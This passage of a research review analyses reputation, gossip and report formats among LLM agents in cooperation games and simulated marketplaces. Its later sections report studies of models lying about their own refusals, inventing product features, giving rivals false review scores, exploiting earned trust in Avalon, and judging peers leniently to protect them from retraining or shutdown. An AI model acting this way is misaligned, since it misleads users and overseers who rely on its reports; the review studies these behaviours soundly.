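Reputation helped, but much less than the alternatives, apparently because the agents did not reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as a reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so agents had no reason to build a good record.

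The average was lower with the richer record (0.23) than with the simpler one (0.32), although the richer record should have helped agents recognise justified refusals. The difference is within the margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history may have done more harm than good, at least in the form they presented it. The result is a reason for designers not to assume that agents will apply a sophisticated assessment rule just because the log contains the necessary facts.

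In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation worked better when another round was less likely, whereas most models in ALIGN cooperated more as the future mattered more. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments covered different ranges. A cooperator in CoopEval loses 1 and gives the partner 2, so selfish agents could cooperate if the chance of another round was at least 0.5. CoopEval tested only chances above that threshold (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9), while ALIGN tested values on both sides of its threshold of 0.2. The decline in CoopEval is still odd, because a longer future should not make cooperation less attractive.

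Other differences between the experiments could explain the lower cooperation in CoopEval. Help is worth five times its cost in ALIGN but only twice its cost in CoopEval. Each ALIGN population ran on one model, while CoopEval mixed six. ALIGN's messages also carry praise and blame, which CoopEval's bare records lack. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with a 1 or a 0 that had no agreed meaning, cooperation by o4-mini fell from 98% to 20%. CoopEval's records had clear meanings, though, so this explains at most part of the difference.

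### Letting agents choose whom to tell and whom to drop

In ALIGN, every recipient must post and no agent can choose its partners. Real agents usually have more freedom. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system in which agents decide whether to gossip and to whom. After an encounter, an agent updates a written opinion of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and may keep or cut their connection.

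If the agent chooses to gossip, it picks a listener. The listener rates the story's credibility based on the teller's reputation and on how much past gossip it has judged unreliable. It then revises its opinion of the agent the story is about and can drop that agent as a partner. It cannot form a new connection with an agent it knows only from gossip.

Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents on GPT-4o Mini, with prompts describing half of them as self-interested and half as prosocial. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and traded investments. The table gives the share of cooperative choices at the end of the runs.

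| Set-up | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Opinions but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no stored opinions | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip from RepuNet lowered performance by only 2 to 4 points, about the size of the error margins. Removing stored opinions lowered it far more. This doesn't conflict with ALIGN, because RepuNet agents can meet again and choose partners from experience. Gossip adds little when agents already know most of their partners. A purchasing agent that buys from a new supplier every week is closer to the agents in ALIGN, which learn about partners only from others' reports.

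The last row is more puzzling. With neither opinions nor gossip, agents running on GPT-4o Mini cooperated on 9% of turns in the prisoner's dilemma. Half the agents had prosocial prompts, so most of those must have stopped cooperating too. In ALIGN, the same model cooperated almost regardless of incentives, despite a prompt that called it self-interested. In this experiment, agents could meet a defector again, and half the prompts described characters who seek gains even at others' expense. Evidently, a finding that a model cooperates regardless of incentives applies to a particular game and prompt, and may not hold if either changes.

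In RepuNet's energy-saving game, Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of gossip was positive and that agents with better reputations were gossiped about more, so an agent that others rarely gossip about may have a poor reputation. They also repeated the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both reached 95% cooperation with RepuNet, compared with 10% and 25% without it.

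### Whether cooperation survives selection and learning

Operators replace agents that do badly and copy those that do well, so a population that cooperates today may stop cooperating after several rounds of replacement. Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated this with 12 agents in a version of the donation game where donors choose how much to give and recipients receive double that amount. Donors see what the recipient gave in its last encounter as donor, and they can follow that chain back up to three encounters.

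After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, form their own and join the next game, and the process runs for ten generations. Giving is risky because survival depends on rank. When a donor gives 3 units, it loses 3 and a rival gains 6.

Of the three models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to become more cooperative. In the best run of each model, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. The more generous Claude agents were also more likely to survive. Letting agents give up resources to punish others raised cooperation further among Claude agents but not among the others.

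Results varied widely across the five runs for Claude and for Gemini, while cooperation among GPT-4o agents declined in all five. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that small differences at the start determine how cooperation develops in a population. The variation resembles the split between runs in ALIGN, and it means that a designer learns rather little from piloting a market once. All three models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method, which can show whether cooperation lasts after operators begin to copy the most successful agents.

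An agent can also adapt through training, as Lin and colleagues' learning program did. Their method values an act by multiplying the change in the learner's reputation by the change in what a future donor gives in response to that reputation.

Suppose a learner raises its contribution by 0.1, which lowers its own payoff by 0.1. If the report on it improves by 0.08 points, and donors give 0.5 more for each extra point, its next donor gives 0.04 more. With b = 5, that is worth 0.2 to the learner. It gains 0.1 overall, so training pushes it to give more. The program fits models of the other agents from public observations to estimate how contributions affect reports and how reports affect donations.

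Lin and colleagues' program also learned how to rate others. Its signals were numbers between 0 and 1 with no initial meaning, and it learned from the other agents' reactions that a high number was praise. Language models start with an advantage because they can already interpret praise and criticism. Because the other agents followed fixed rules, the result doesn't show that a group of learners would arrive at such a rule together.

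### When a good reputation is misleading

In the settings discussed so far, a good record has been at least a fair sign of future conduct. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied a setting where a good record is barely a sign of future conduct. Agents running on GPT-5.1 played 188 games of Avalon, a board game in which a good team tries to complete missions and a hidden evil minority tries to sabotage them. In most of the games, agents kept private notes on one another from earlier games, and they also cited these notes to one another in discussion.

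Roles were assigned at random in every game, so a player that had a good role in one game was no more likely to have one in the next. The agents still favoured players with good reputations. In a series of 50 games with the same five players, the two with the best reputations after game 20 got 150 places on approved teams in the remaining games, while the two with the worst got 103. That is 46% more, or 38% more excluding the times players chose themselves. Because each group had only two players, chance differences in their roles may explain part of the gap.

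Some agents noticed the problem. In game 35, one warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role. Evil players won 40 of 60 games when agents kept notes and 48 of 60 when they didn't. Memory may therefore have helped the good team a little, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Evil players also learned to exploit trust. In 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, they let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one. The share was 36% across most of the low-effort games and zero in a separate batch of six. The prompts told evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy, so this is evidence of ability, not inclination. It still complicates the encouraging result from ALIGN, because a model that can work out the value of a good reputation can also work out when to exploit it.

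### Testing one's own agents

Results vary so much with the model, the prompt and the game that a designer should test the agents that will use the system. A simple test changes only the log. For example, the designer could offer the purchasing agent the same $40 translation many times, showing it a clean log for the translator in half the trials and a log with a credible complaint about missing clauses in the other half.

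The agent hires the translator in 92 of 100 trials with the clean log and in 68 of 100 with the complaint. The gap of 24 percentage points shows that it reads the log. Whether that gap makes careful work profitable depends on the translator's costs. In the earlier example, a thorough check cost $4 and the next job earned $12. A bad report would cost the translator an average of 24% of $12, or $2.88, so a selfish translator would skip the check. The gap would have to be at least about 33 points for the check to be worth $4.

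With 100 trials of each kind, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points, so the true gap could be from 13 to 35 points. The designer can't yet rule out that the log works well enough. With 400 trials of each kind and the same rates, the range would narrow to 19 to 29 points. The designer would then know that the agent needs clearer instructions about bad reports, or that the translator needs some other reason to do the check, such as a deposit.

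## Choosing what a report may say, from scores to mockery

An agent can respond only to what the log's format allows a witness to record. The translator's fourth client got its contract on time, with two clauses missing. Five common formats would store that experience like this:

| Format | The entry | What a reader can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0 | What went wrong, or how badly |
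| Numerical score | 60 out of 100 | What went wrong |
| Typed scores | Punctuality 100, completeness 60, accuracy not checked | Which clauses were missing |
| Free text | "On time, but clauses 14 and 15 were missing." | How the job compares with other clients' jobs |
| Free text with a declared tone | The same sentence, labelled "complaint" | Whether another client would have chosen the same label |

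### One bit with an agreed meaning

A program can count bits without interpreting anything. To test whether bits are enough, Zhu and colleagues replaced each of ALIGN's written messages with a 1 or a 0. In one condition, the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. In the other, they all knew that 1 signalled approval and 0 a warning. The table shows the percentage of turns on which donors helped, at γ = 0.99.

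| Model | Bit, no agreed meaning | Bit, agreed meaning | Full gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 99 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 36 | 69 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 87 | 100 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 81 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26 | 47 | 60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 100 | 99 |

Across the eight models, the average is 43% for a bit without an agreed meaning, 77% for a bit with one, and 86% for text. One line of instructions therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain that full gossip produced over the bit without an agreed meaning.

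An o4-mini run without an agreed meaning shows why that line matters. The donor refused to help because it could not count on anyone reading the signal as praise or blame. The recipient then posted a 0 to warn others about the refusal, as the agreed meaning would have required. Although both agents ran on the same model, the donor had no assurance that the recipient would choose this obvious code.

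When the bit had an agreed meaning, it did at least as well as text for both DeepSeek modes, o4-mini and GPT-4o Mini. The other four models cooperated less with the bit, by 13 to 33 points, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that bits cannot fully replace written gossip. Text may well help some models, but this experiment is rather thin evidence that it does. Each figure averages five runs, and these four models' runs varied a lot. Qwen3's drop of 33 points has a standard error of about 28, and none of the other three drops is much larger than its own standard error.

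A one-bit report also suits the donation game unusually well, because a donor has only two choices. In the investment game, an agent that receives 18 units may return any amount from 0 to 18. If an investor put in 6 and got back 7, it isn't clear whether the return deserves a 1 or a 0. Even in the donation game, a bit omits the share of the donor's resources that the gift took, which the recipient's prompt states. A recipient could write that a donor gave one of its last two units, but a bit can't distinguish that from a gift by a donor with 40.

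### The same act, judged by different models

An approving or warning bit records a verdict, which depends on the assessment rule of the model that gives it. Agent D, which refused to help the known defector M, gets a good mark under simple standing and a bad one under image scoring. Pires and colleagues measured how often each of their 21 models gave a good verdict in such cases. Nearly all the models always approved of helping a good recipient. The table gives the percentage of good verdicts in the other three cases for seven of the models.

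| Model | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 96 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 46 | 1 |
| Grok 2 | 0 | 72 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 100 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 100 | 69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 27 | 83 |

Suppose D refuses ten known cheats. At these rates, it would get one or two good marks if Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the refusals, and about eight if Llama 3.3 70B did. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and judged people with names such as Liam and Alice, so a current model judging another AI agent may decide differently. Still, the spread suggests that it would be a mistake to add up verdicts from different models as if they meant the same thing. Pires and colleagues also found that, within most model families, newer and larger versions were more willing to excuse a refusal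 to help a bad recipient. An operator that upgrades its model may therefore change its agent's verdicts without intending to.

Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and region that the names suggested, which should have been irrelevant. Verdicts varied more when the situation was vague, as in "Liam needs help", than when someone needed money to eat. If a model has to judge conduct, a designer can replace names with random labels and require the report to state what the recipient asked for and what it would have cost.

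Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to choose between good and bad, mostly when the donor had not helped or the description did not mention costs. Pires and colleagues left those answers out of their averages, which is reasonable in a survey. A marketplace that did the same would lose mainly reports of donors not helping, which are the ones it needs most. Adding a third option, "cannot judge", would keep those reports.

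Instructions can change a model's rule, though not always as a designer would want. In one variant, Pires and colleagues told models that their opinions could affect other people's willingness to help and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. Every model they tried this on moved towards image scoring. A marketplace might give its witnesses similar instructions, which would bring back the punisher's problem, because donors would lose standing by refusing to help cheats. Asking models to imagine themselves in the donor's place had no consistent effect. It made Phi-4 more willing to excuse refusals and moved Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning.

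All this is another reason to compute each agent's standing by one fixed rule. Witnesses then report only the act, and any reader can recompute the standing, although it is still a single bit.

### What a score hides

A score from 0 to 100 can express degree, which a single bit cannot, but averaging scores removes information. Suppose one translator earns 90 on each of ten jobs, and another earns 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth because it never delivered. Both average 90, but a client with a deadline this evening should prefer the first. Publishing the lowest score or the full distribution alongside the average would reveal the difference.

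An average also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. VouchNet, a small service on which AI agents review one another, reports its confidence along with each score and gives more weight to reviews from trusted reviewers. A simple way to account for the number of reports is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An agent with three favorable reports out of three then scores 4/5, or 80%. An agent with 95 out of 100 scores 96/102, or 94%, although its raw percentage is lower.

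Scores from different witnesses may not be comparable. One client might give 60 to a job with a serious fault, while another gives 60 to ordinary competent work. The problem is worse if clients can choose different scales, as they can on ERC-8004.

Typed scores break the number into parts, such as punctuality, completeness and accuracy. Project NANDA's registry does this, with separate signals for accuracy, timeliness and incidents. Readers can then weight the parts by their own priorities. The fourth client's ratings of 100 for punctuality and 60 for completeness average 80, but a buyer of contracts who gives completeness nine times the weight of punctuality gets 64.

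This works only if the witness can judge each part. A client that can't read the target language has no basis for an accuracy score, so a form that requires one will collect guesses. An annoyed client may also mark everything down, and then the scores no longer measure the parts separately. A form also covers only the faults its designer thought of. If the translator passed the contract to a competitor, a client could record that in a text box, but not under punctuality, completeness or accuracy.

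### What free text adds

Besides giving reasons, an agent writing free text can mention an unexpected fault and propose a response. In one of ALIGN's sample messages, a recipient named Luke wrote that "Max's repeated defection, including in this round, undermines trust" and that such behavior called for harsh criticism to discourage exploitation.

Those parts rest on different evidence. Luke saw only one refusal and must have learned of the others from the log. Suppose four recipients report Max in turn, and each correctly mentions all the refusals so far. A reader that adds up the claims counts 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 refusals, when there were four. A format can prevent this by giving the witness separate fields for what it saw and what it read.

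Text can also make an error more convincing. In another sample, a Qwen3 recipient reported that a donor who had just helped it had defected. It condemned the donor at length and advised others to withhold help until the donor showed it was willing to reciprocate. A Gemini recipient made the opposite mistake and warmly thanked a donor who had refused to help. A wrong bit would have shown readers only a digit, but these reports gave them a fluent argument based on something that never happened, with no details they could check.

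ALIGN's written messages worked without an agreed meaning, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation they observed may depend partly on human ideas about reputation, punishment and politeness that the models absorbed in training. They suggest studying how these ideas vary between languages and cultures. For example, one agent might write "The contract might have been more complete" as a mild remark, while another might mean it as a serious complaint.

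### ALIGN's five tones

The five tones that ALIGN's witnesses choose from add some structure to free text. The prompts define them as follows:

- Praising expresses gratitude and a positive evaluation.
- Neutral is an objective, matter-of-fact assessment.
- Complaint conveys mild disappointment.
- Criticism is a harsh negative evaluation.
- Mocking uses sarcastic ridicule.

The first four form a scale from approval to strong disapproval. Mocking doesn't fit on it, because its definition describes a manner of speaking rather than a degree of severity. An agent might mock either a trivial lapse or a fraud.

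Agents usually praised cooperation but did not reliably condemn defection. In the indirect reciprocity game, where both agents choose at the same time, reasoning models used a negative tone after 42.6% of defections and chat models after 38.2%. These figures combine complaint, criticism and mockery, so they don't measure mockery alone. The other reports of defection were neutral or praising. This may be because both agents often defect in this game, and a witness that has just defected may see little to complain about. In the donation game, where only the donor acts, reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while chat models mostly stayed neutral.

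Such rates matter if a program scores only a report's tone. Suppose every later donor refuses an agent whose last report had a negative tone, and helps all others. With γ = 0.99, c = 1 and b = 5, a defector with a 42.6% chance of a negative report expects to lose 0.426 × 4.95, or about 2.1, which is more than the 1 it saves. If help is worth only 2 to the recipient, the expected loss falls to 0.84, so defecting is the better choice. A reader of the full message would do better, because a report with a neutral tone can still state that the donor refused.

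The gap between chat and reasoning models in the donation game creates another problem, because a report's tone depends partly on which model wrote it. A defector whose recipients ran on chat models would tend to have a milder record than one whose recipients ran on reasoning models, even if both had refused equally often.

### The case for harsh words, and the case against mockery

Zhu and colleagues describe negative gossip as a verbal punishment that a witness can give without any loss to itself. It warns the defector, and anyone else who reads it, that others may refuse to help a defector in future. They cite the anthropologist Polly Wiessner's 2005 study of the Ju/'hoansi, in which spoken criticism helped enforce a community's norms. Gossip also avoids some of the difficulties of punishing by refusal, because a witness can write at once, whereas a refusal has to wait until the defector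 meets a donor willing to risk its own reputation.

Some agents gave this reason themselves. In a reflection written by DeepSeek's thinking model, the agent Luke explained that criticism would deter future defection and so raise Luke's own long-term payoff.

It is less clear whether harshness adds anything to a plain report. People may dread ridicule for its own sake, but under ALIGN's rules, messages do not directly change anyone's payoff. An agent that cares only about its payoff therefore has reason to mind an insult only if it affects what readers do. If donors already refuse any agent that let down a recipient in good standing, reporting that "D refused a recipient in good standing" deters D as much as mockery would. Harsh words help only if they make readers react more strongly or tell them how serious the act was, and a severity field could convey the seriousness more clearly.

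A reader that misses the sarcasm in a mocking report learns the opposite of what the witness meant. Mockery also tends to leave out the facts, because a witness that lists the missing clauses has little need to mock. A few sarcastic entries could also encourage more, because ALIGN's agents read the log before they write, and language models tend to pick up the style of the text they read.

A mocked agent may also retaliate. ALIGN makes this difficult, because a donor never meets the same recipient again and so never gets to review it. On a marketplace where buyers and sellers rate each other, the translator could mock the buyer in return, and later readers would find reviews that were mostly about the quarrel and said little about the translations. Competitors with no real grievance can also punish an agent this way at no loss to themselves, and Zhu and colleagues warn that reputation systems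 without safeguards could spread defamation and shut out agents unfairly.

ALIGN's results can't settle the argument because the one-bit tests removed the facts, the explanation and the tone together, so a loss of cooperation might come from any of them. To find out what mockery contributes, an experimenter would have to vary only the tone.

### One refusal in three versions

Suppose the fourth client asked for the two missing clauses and the translator refused to supply them. The client could report this in three ways:

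- **Factual report:** "Clauses 14 and 15 were missing. I asked for them the same day and the translator refused to supply them."
- **Criticism:** "A bad translator that exploits its clients. It refused to fix its own mistake. Avoid it."
- **Sarcasm:** "Thank you for such good service! I could not have asked for more help."

A simple scoring program might look for keywords, as Pires and colleagues did with their models' answers. They counted an answer as good if it contained "good" but not "bad", and as bad if it contained only "bad". That suits a survey that asks for one word, though even there Llama 2 13B often gave long explanations containing both words, which the rule couldn't classify. The rule is unsafe for gossip, as the next table shows. The translator starts with three favorable reports, which give it a score of 80% under the rule of succession.

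| Version | What a careful reader learns | Keyword verdict | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual report | Which clauses were missing, and that the translator refused to supply them | None | 80% |
| Criticism | That it refused to correct a mistake, and that the client is angry | Bad | 67% |
| Sarcasm | Nothing certain | Good | 83% |

The most informative report has no effect on the score, while the sarcastic one improves it. It also makes the score look better supported, because the score is now based on four reports.

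A language model that replaced the keyword rule should have little trouble with the factual report or the criticism. The sarcasm is harder to recognise because a satisfied client could have written the same words. The reader needs information from outside the message, such as an earlier complaint from the same client or a declared tone. If the report were labelled "mocking", a program could count it as negative and lower the score to 67%, but the label would not show that clauses were missing.

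The versions also differ in what anyone can check. An auditor can check against the original whether the delivered file includes clauses 14 and 15. The criticism contains one checkable fact, the refusal, but the claim that the translator exploits its clients generalises from a single job.

A form could preserve the useful part of all three. It would record that the job arrived on time, that clauses 14 and 15 were missing, that the client asked for a correction and that the translator refused. It would also record that the client saw all this itself. The client could add a comment in any tone, but the comment would not affect the score.

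### Testing the effect of tone

The earlier test of the purchasing agent can also measure the effect of tone. Suppose the agent hires the translator in 92% of trials with a clean log, 68% when the log contains a factual complaint about missing clauses, and 56% when the designer rewrites the same facts as harsh criticism. If the next job is worth $12 to the translator, the expected loss is $2.88 from the factual complaint and $4.32 from the harsh one. Only the harsh version makes the $4 check worthwhile, which seems like a good argument for allowing it.

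The designer should then try equally harsh criticism of a trivial fault, such as an untidy file name. If hiring falls to about 56% again, the agent is responding to the tone and not the fault, and an angry or dishonest client could do as much damage over a file name as over two missing clauses. In that case it would be better to remove the tone before the agent reads the log and tell the agent directly how seriously to take a missing clause.

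## Getting witnesses to report truthfully

A client whose translator left two clauses out of a contract has little reason to tell anyone. Its job is over, and an accurate report mainly helps later clients. It might do better by saying nothing, praising the translator in return for praise or, if it sells translations itself, exaggerating the fault.

### Why honesty is only weakly optimal

In the plan that Zhu and colleagues use to argue that gossip can sustain cooperation, a recipient's report is always about another agent, so it does not affect the recipient's own payoff. They conclude that the recipient has no reason to lie, but it has no reason to tell the truth either. Truthful reporting is only weakly optimal, meaning that no other choice would give the recipient a higher payoff but at least one would give it the same payoff. The repaired plan with simple standing has the same weakness.

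Even a tiny gain can stop a selfish client from reporting truthfully. If writing a report costs two cents of computing, the client stays silent. If a competitor of the translator pays ten cents for a bad report, the client writes one. ALIGN avoids silence because its recipients must publish a message every time, and publishing is free.

A badly chosen rule can also give witnesses a strong incentive to lie. Under the community-wide trigger, a recipient that truthfully reported a refusal would end all cooperation and lose future payoffs worth about 196.5 at γ = 0.99, so it falsely reports that the donor helped. Donors can foresee this and refuse to help without fear of being reported.

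ALIGN's agents often gave a reason for honesty that isn't part of the equilibrium. One o4-mini recipient reasoned that praising a helpful donor supports a norm of generosity, and that a negative tone might reduce cooperation and therefore its own reward. That could be true in a group of nine, but in a market of thousands one false report hardly changes the general level of cooperation, and an agent that works this out loses its reason to be honest.

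### What a witness can gain by lying

A witness that competes with the actor can gain by giving it an unfairly bad report. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies this in a simulated scientific conference where every agent submits papers and reviews its competitors' papers. A falsely low score can get a rival's paper rejected and free one place, but the reviewer can't choose who gets it. If the place goes at random to one of the rejected papers, a reviewer with few papers among them gains very little. If the reviewer belongs to an alliance of five and cares about the success of all five members, it gains five times as much at the same risk of discovery.

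Suppose a bad report costs a translator its next job, worth $12, and the job goes at random to one of ten competitors. A competitor that files a false bad report gains $1.20 on average. If the platform audits 1% of reports and bars a liar from two jobs, the expected penalty is 1% of $24, or $0.24, so lying pays. The platform would have to audit 5% of reports to deter a lone competitor and 25% to deter a member of an alliance of five.

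Li and colleagues also ran the game with language models as authors and reviewers. Each run had 50 agents, including two alliances of five. A reviewer could give a rival's paper its honest score or a score two levels lower. The table shows how often reviewers in worlds with alliances chose the lower score when they had the option.

| Rule | DeepSeek, no allies | DeepSeek, with allies | Qwen, no allies | Qwen, with allies |
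|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent may submit three papers | 12% | 75% | 13% | 30% |
| Agents with better past scores may submit more | 20% | 80% | 11% | 32% |
| Three papers each, and allies told to count only their own | 12% | 39% | 15% | 26% |

In the last row, allies had no more to gain from a false score than other reviewers did, but they still gave more false scores. Membership alone seems to have made the models harsher towards outsiders. The models also gave allies' papers the top score in at least 94% of cases on average.

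The prompts listed the false scores as permitted choices, so these rates don't show how often an agent would think of lying by itself. The reviewers without allies are also more honest than they may appear in the table. In the larger simulation, the reviewers were simple programs that maximised their acceptances. They lied 10% of the time when everyone had the same submission limit and 61% of the time when past scores set the limit, because a low score then also hurts a rival in later rounds. The language models responded much less to that incentive, or not at all.

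A witness may also distort a report to protect an ally, such as a regular supplier it wants to keep in business or one that belongs to the same operator. A client may also withhold praise, for example by keeping quiet about an excellent translator to avoid a longer queue.

When the parties rate each other, an agent may also trade praise for praise, or hold back a complaint for fear of retaliation. For example, the translator might return whatever rating the client gives it. If a good rating is worth $2 to the client and a bad one costs it $2, an honest complaint would then leave the client $4 worse off than praise would.

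Wanting to look strict can encourage recipients to report honestly. A donor can safely refuse a recipient that never reports. Under simple standing, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a bad report lowers the donor's payoff by 4.95, so refusing benefits the donor unless the recipient reports at least 20% of refusals. A recipient with a record of reporting refusals therefore gets more help.

A donor's incentive to help depends on how much likelier a bad report is after a refusal than after help, so indiscriminate harshness does not have this effect. If a recipient condemns 90% of donors that refuse and 80% of those that help, a donor that refuses loses on average only 0.1 × 4.95, or about 0.5, which is less than the 1 it saves. A recipient can thus gain enough from accurate reporting to make it worthwhile, but only if donors can see how accurate each recipient has been, including which deals it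 never reported. A public list of completed deals would reveal the unreported ones.

### False reports in ALIGN

Some false reports have no apparent motive. The Gemini recipient thanked a donor for help the donor never gave, and the Qwen3 recipient condemned a donor for refusing when the donor had helped. Neither recipient gained anything, so both reports look more like mistakes than lies, though the messages alone can't show which they were. A designer can check by giving the model the same event several times. If the model is misreading the event, it should make errors in both directions, but if it has a motive, most of its errors should benefit it. Rewarding honesty won't fix a misreading, but the platform can catch one by filling in whether the donor helped and letting the witness write only the comment.

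Actors have a clearer motive to misreport their own conduct. Zhu and colleagues tested this by letting donors publish an account of what they did alongside the recipient's report. In the table, an account is honest if it matches the donor's choice. The last column estimates how many refusals donors reported as help, assuming that donors that helped always said so.

| Model | Donors helped, recipients report alone | Donors helped, both report | Honest accounts | Refusals passed off as help |
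|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100% | 100% | 100% | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | about half |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94% | 73% | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | nearly all |

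The honesty rate is misleading by itself, because a donor that helps has no reason to lie about it. GPT-4o Mini's rate was 91%, but it seems to have lied about almost every refusal. Qwen3's rate was only 36%, though it truthfully reported more than a third of its refusals.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models in this setting, and this holds for five of the eight. With the other three, cooperation was far lower than when only recipients reported. In the first round, one Qwen3 donor reasoned that the recipient would truthfully report the donor's refusal, but that later readers would not know which of two conflicting accounts to believe because neither agent had a track record. A defector can exploit this uncertainty when a log mixes self-reports with witness reports. A designer can prevent this by storing self-reports separately and leaving them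 out of the score.

Sellers' descriptions of their own goods are no more reliable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language-model merchants invented product features at rates of 63 to 80% when they had to compete, despite instructions to be honest. The platform could not check the claims, so it lowered a merchant's rating when complaints exceeded the level that honest sellers receive by mistake, about 7.5% in this market. Merchants invented far fewer features once lying reduced their sales. Telling them the rule in advance did not prompt them to correct their listings, but a short note, sent when their rating fell, did so by reminding them to reconsider what might have caused the drop.

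The method depends on knowing how many complaints an honest seller gets. Yang and colleagues estimate this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works best when near-honest sellers are the largest group. The method also relies on buyers to complain truthfully, because a competitor that files false complaints could push an honest seller above the threshold.

### How models rate other models

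Agents can judge one another reasonably well when nothing is at stake. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents set tasks, answered them and graded one another's answers. Their grades agreed closely with the share of correct answers on two standard tests. On one of these, a test of common misconceptions, peer grades were more accurate than the grades agents gave themselves. But the grades also depended on the order of the answers and whether the grader could see who wrote them.

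Many studies have found that models favour their own work, though some of the evidence is weak. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing each model's ranking of its own answers to medical questions with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Models also favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

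*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose work they were grading. Judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. The results probably differ because this task was designed to remove differences in writing style, while the medical answers were ordinary text that a model might favour because it sounds like its own. Hiding names would then remove only the effect of the label, and a model could still favour text written in its own style.

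Recording which model each witness runs on can help detect bias toward agents on the same model. This is more practical than blind rating, because a client that hires a translator knows whom it is rating. If clients on the translator's own model rate it at 90 on average and all others rate it at 75, the gap may show a bias, or the translator may serve those clients better. Checking a few of the translations would help to tell which.

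Models may also judge one another more leniently when told what their verdicts will lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same 1,520 responses and changed one sentence in the instructions. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 normally flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses to one set of requests as unsafe, but flagged 26.0% when told that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues found no mention of these consequences in a keyword search of the model's written reasoning, though such a search can miss indirect mentions.

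It isn't clear that the judges were protecting the other model. If they were, a warning of permanent shutdown should have had the largest effect, but it lowered the DeepSeek figure by only 2.3 points. Gupta and colleagues also report that judges became more lenient in 58 of 72 comparisons, but that count includes comparisons with no change.

More direct evidence comes from Potter and colleagues in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, who found that models sometimes act to protect another model without being asked. *Peer preservation in LLMs: a replication and deep dive* repeated part of the work and again found that models graded peers too leniently when a bad grade would lead to a shutdown, and more so when they had cooperated well with the peer before. The models were about as lenient towards a human employee who might lose a job, so loyalty among AI systems is probably not the cause.

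ALIGN tells witnesses that their message will be permanent and may affect how others treat the donor. If such a warning softens reports, the log will understate bad conduct most where the stakes are highest. A designer could leave out the consequences and ask witnesses only what happened.

### What makes a lie believable

A witness's lie works only if others believe it. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2021) models this with simple programs that talk only about how honest agents are. In each conversation, two agents pick a subject, either a third agent or one of themselves. Each says how honest the subject is and decides whether to believe the other.

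An agent in the game keeps rough counts of the honest and dishonest statements it thinks each of the others has made. It estimates their honesty by the rule of succession, so three honest statements and one dishonest one give (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. The agent also keeps a list of friends, who speak better of it than others do, and a list of enemies, who speak worse. When it lies, it can promote its friends and disparage its enemies. Most agents have a 10% chance of "blushing" when they lie, which reveals the lie.

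Listeners are suspicious of statements that differ from what they already believe. A liar therefore estimates the listener's opinion and reports a slightly altered version of it. Checking new reports against the existing record in a reputation log can miss small lies for the same reason. The translator has three favorable entries, so a report that it stole the contract would stand out, while a false claim of two small errors on page 9 would not. A careful liar can also spread the damage over several such reports.

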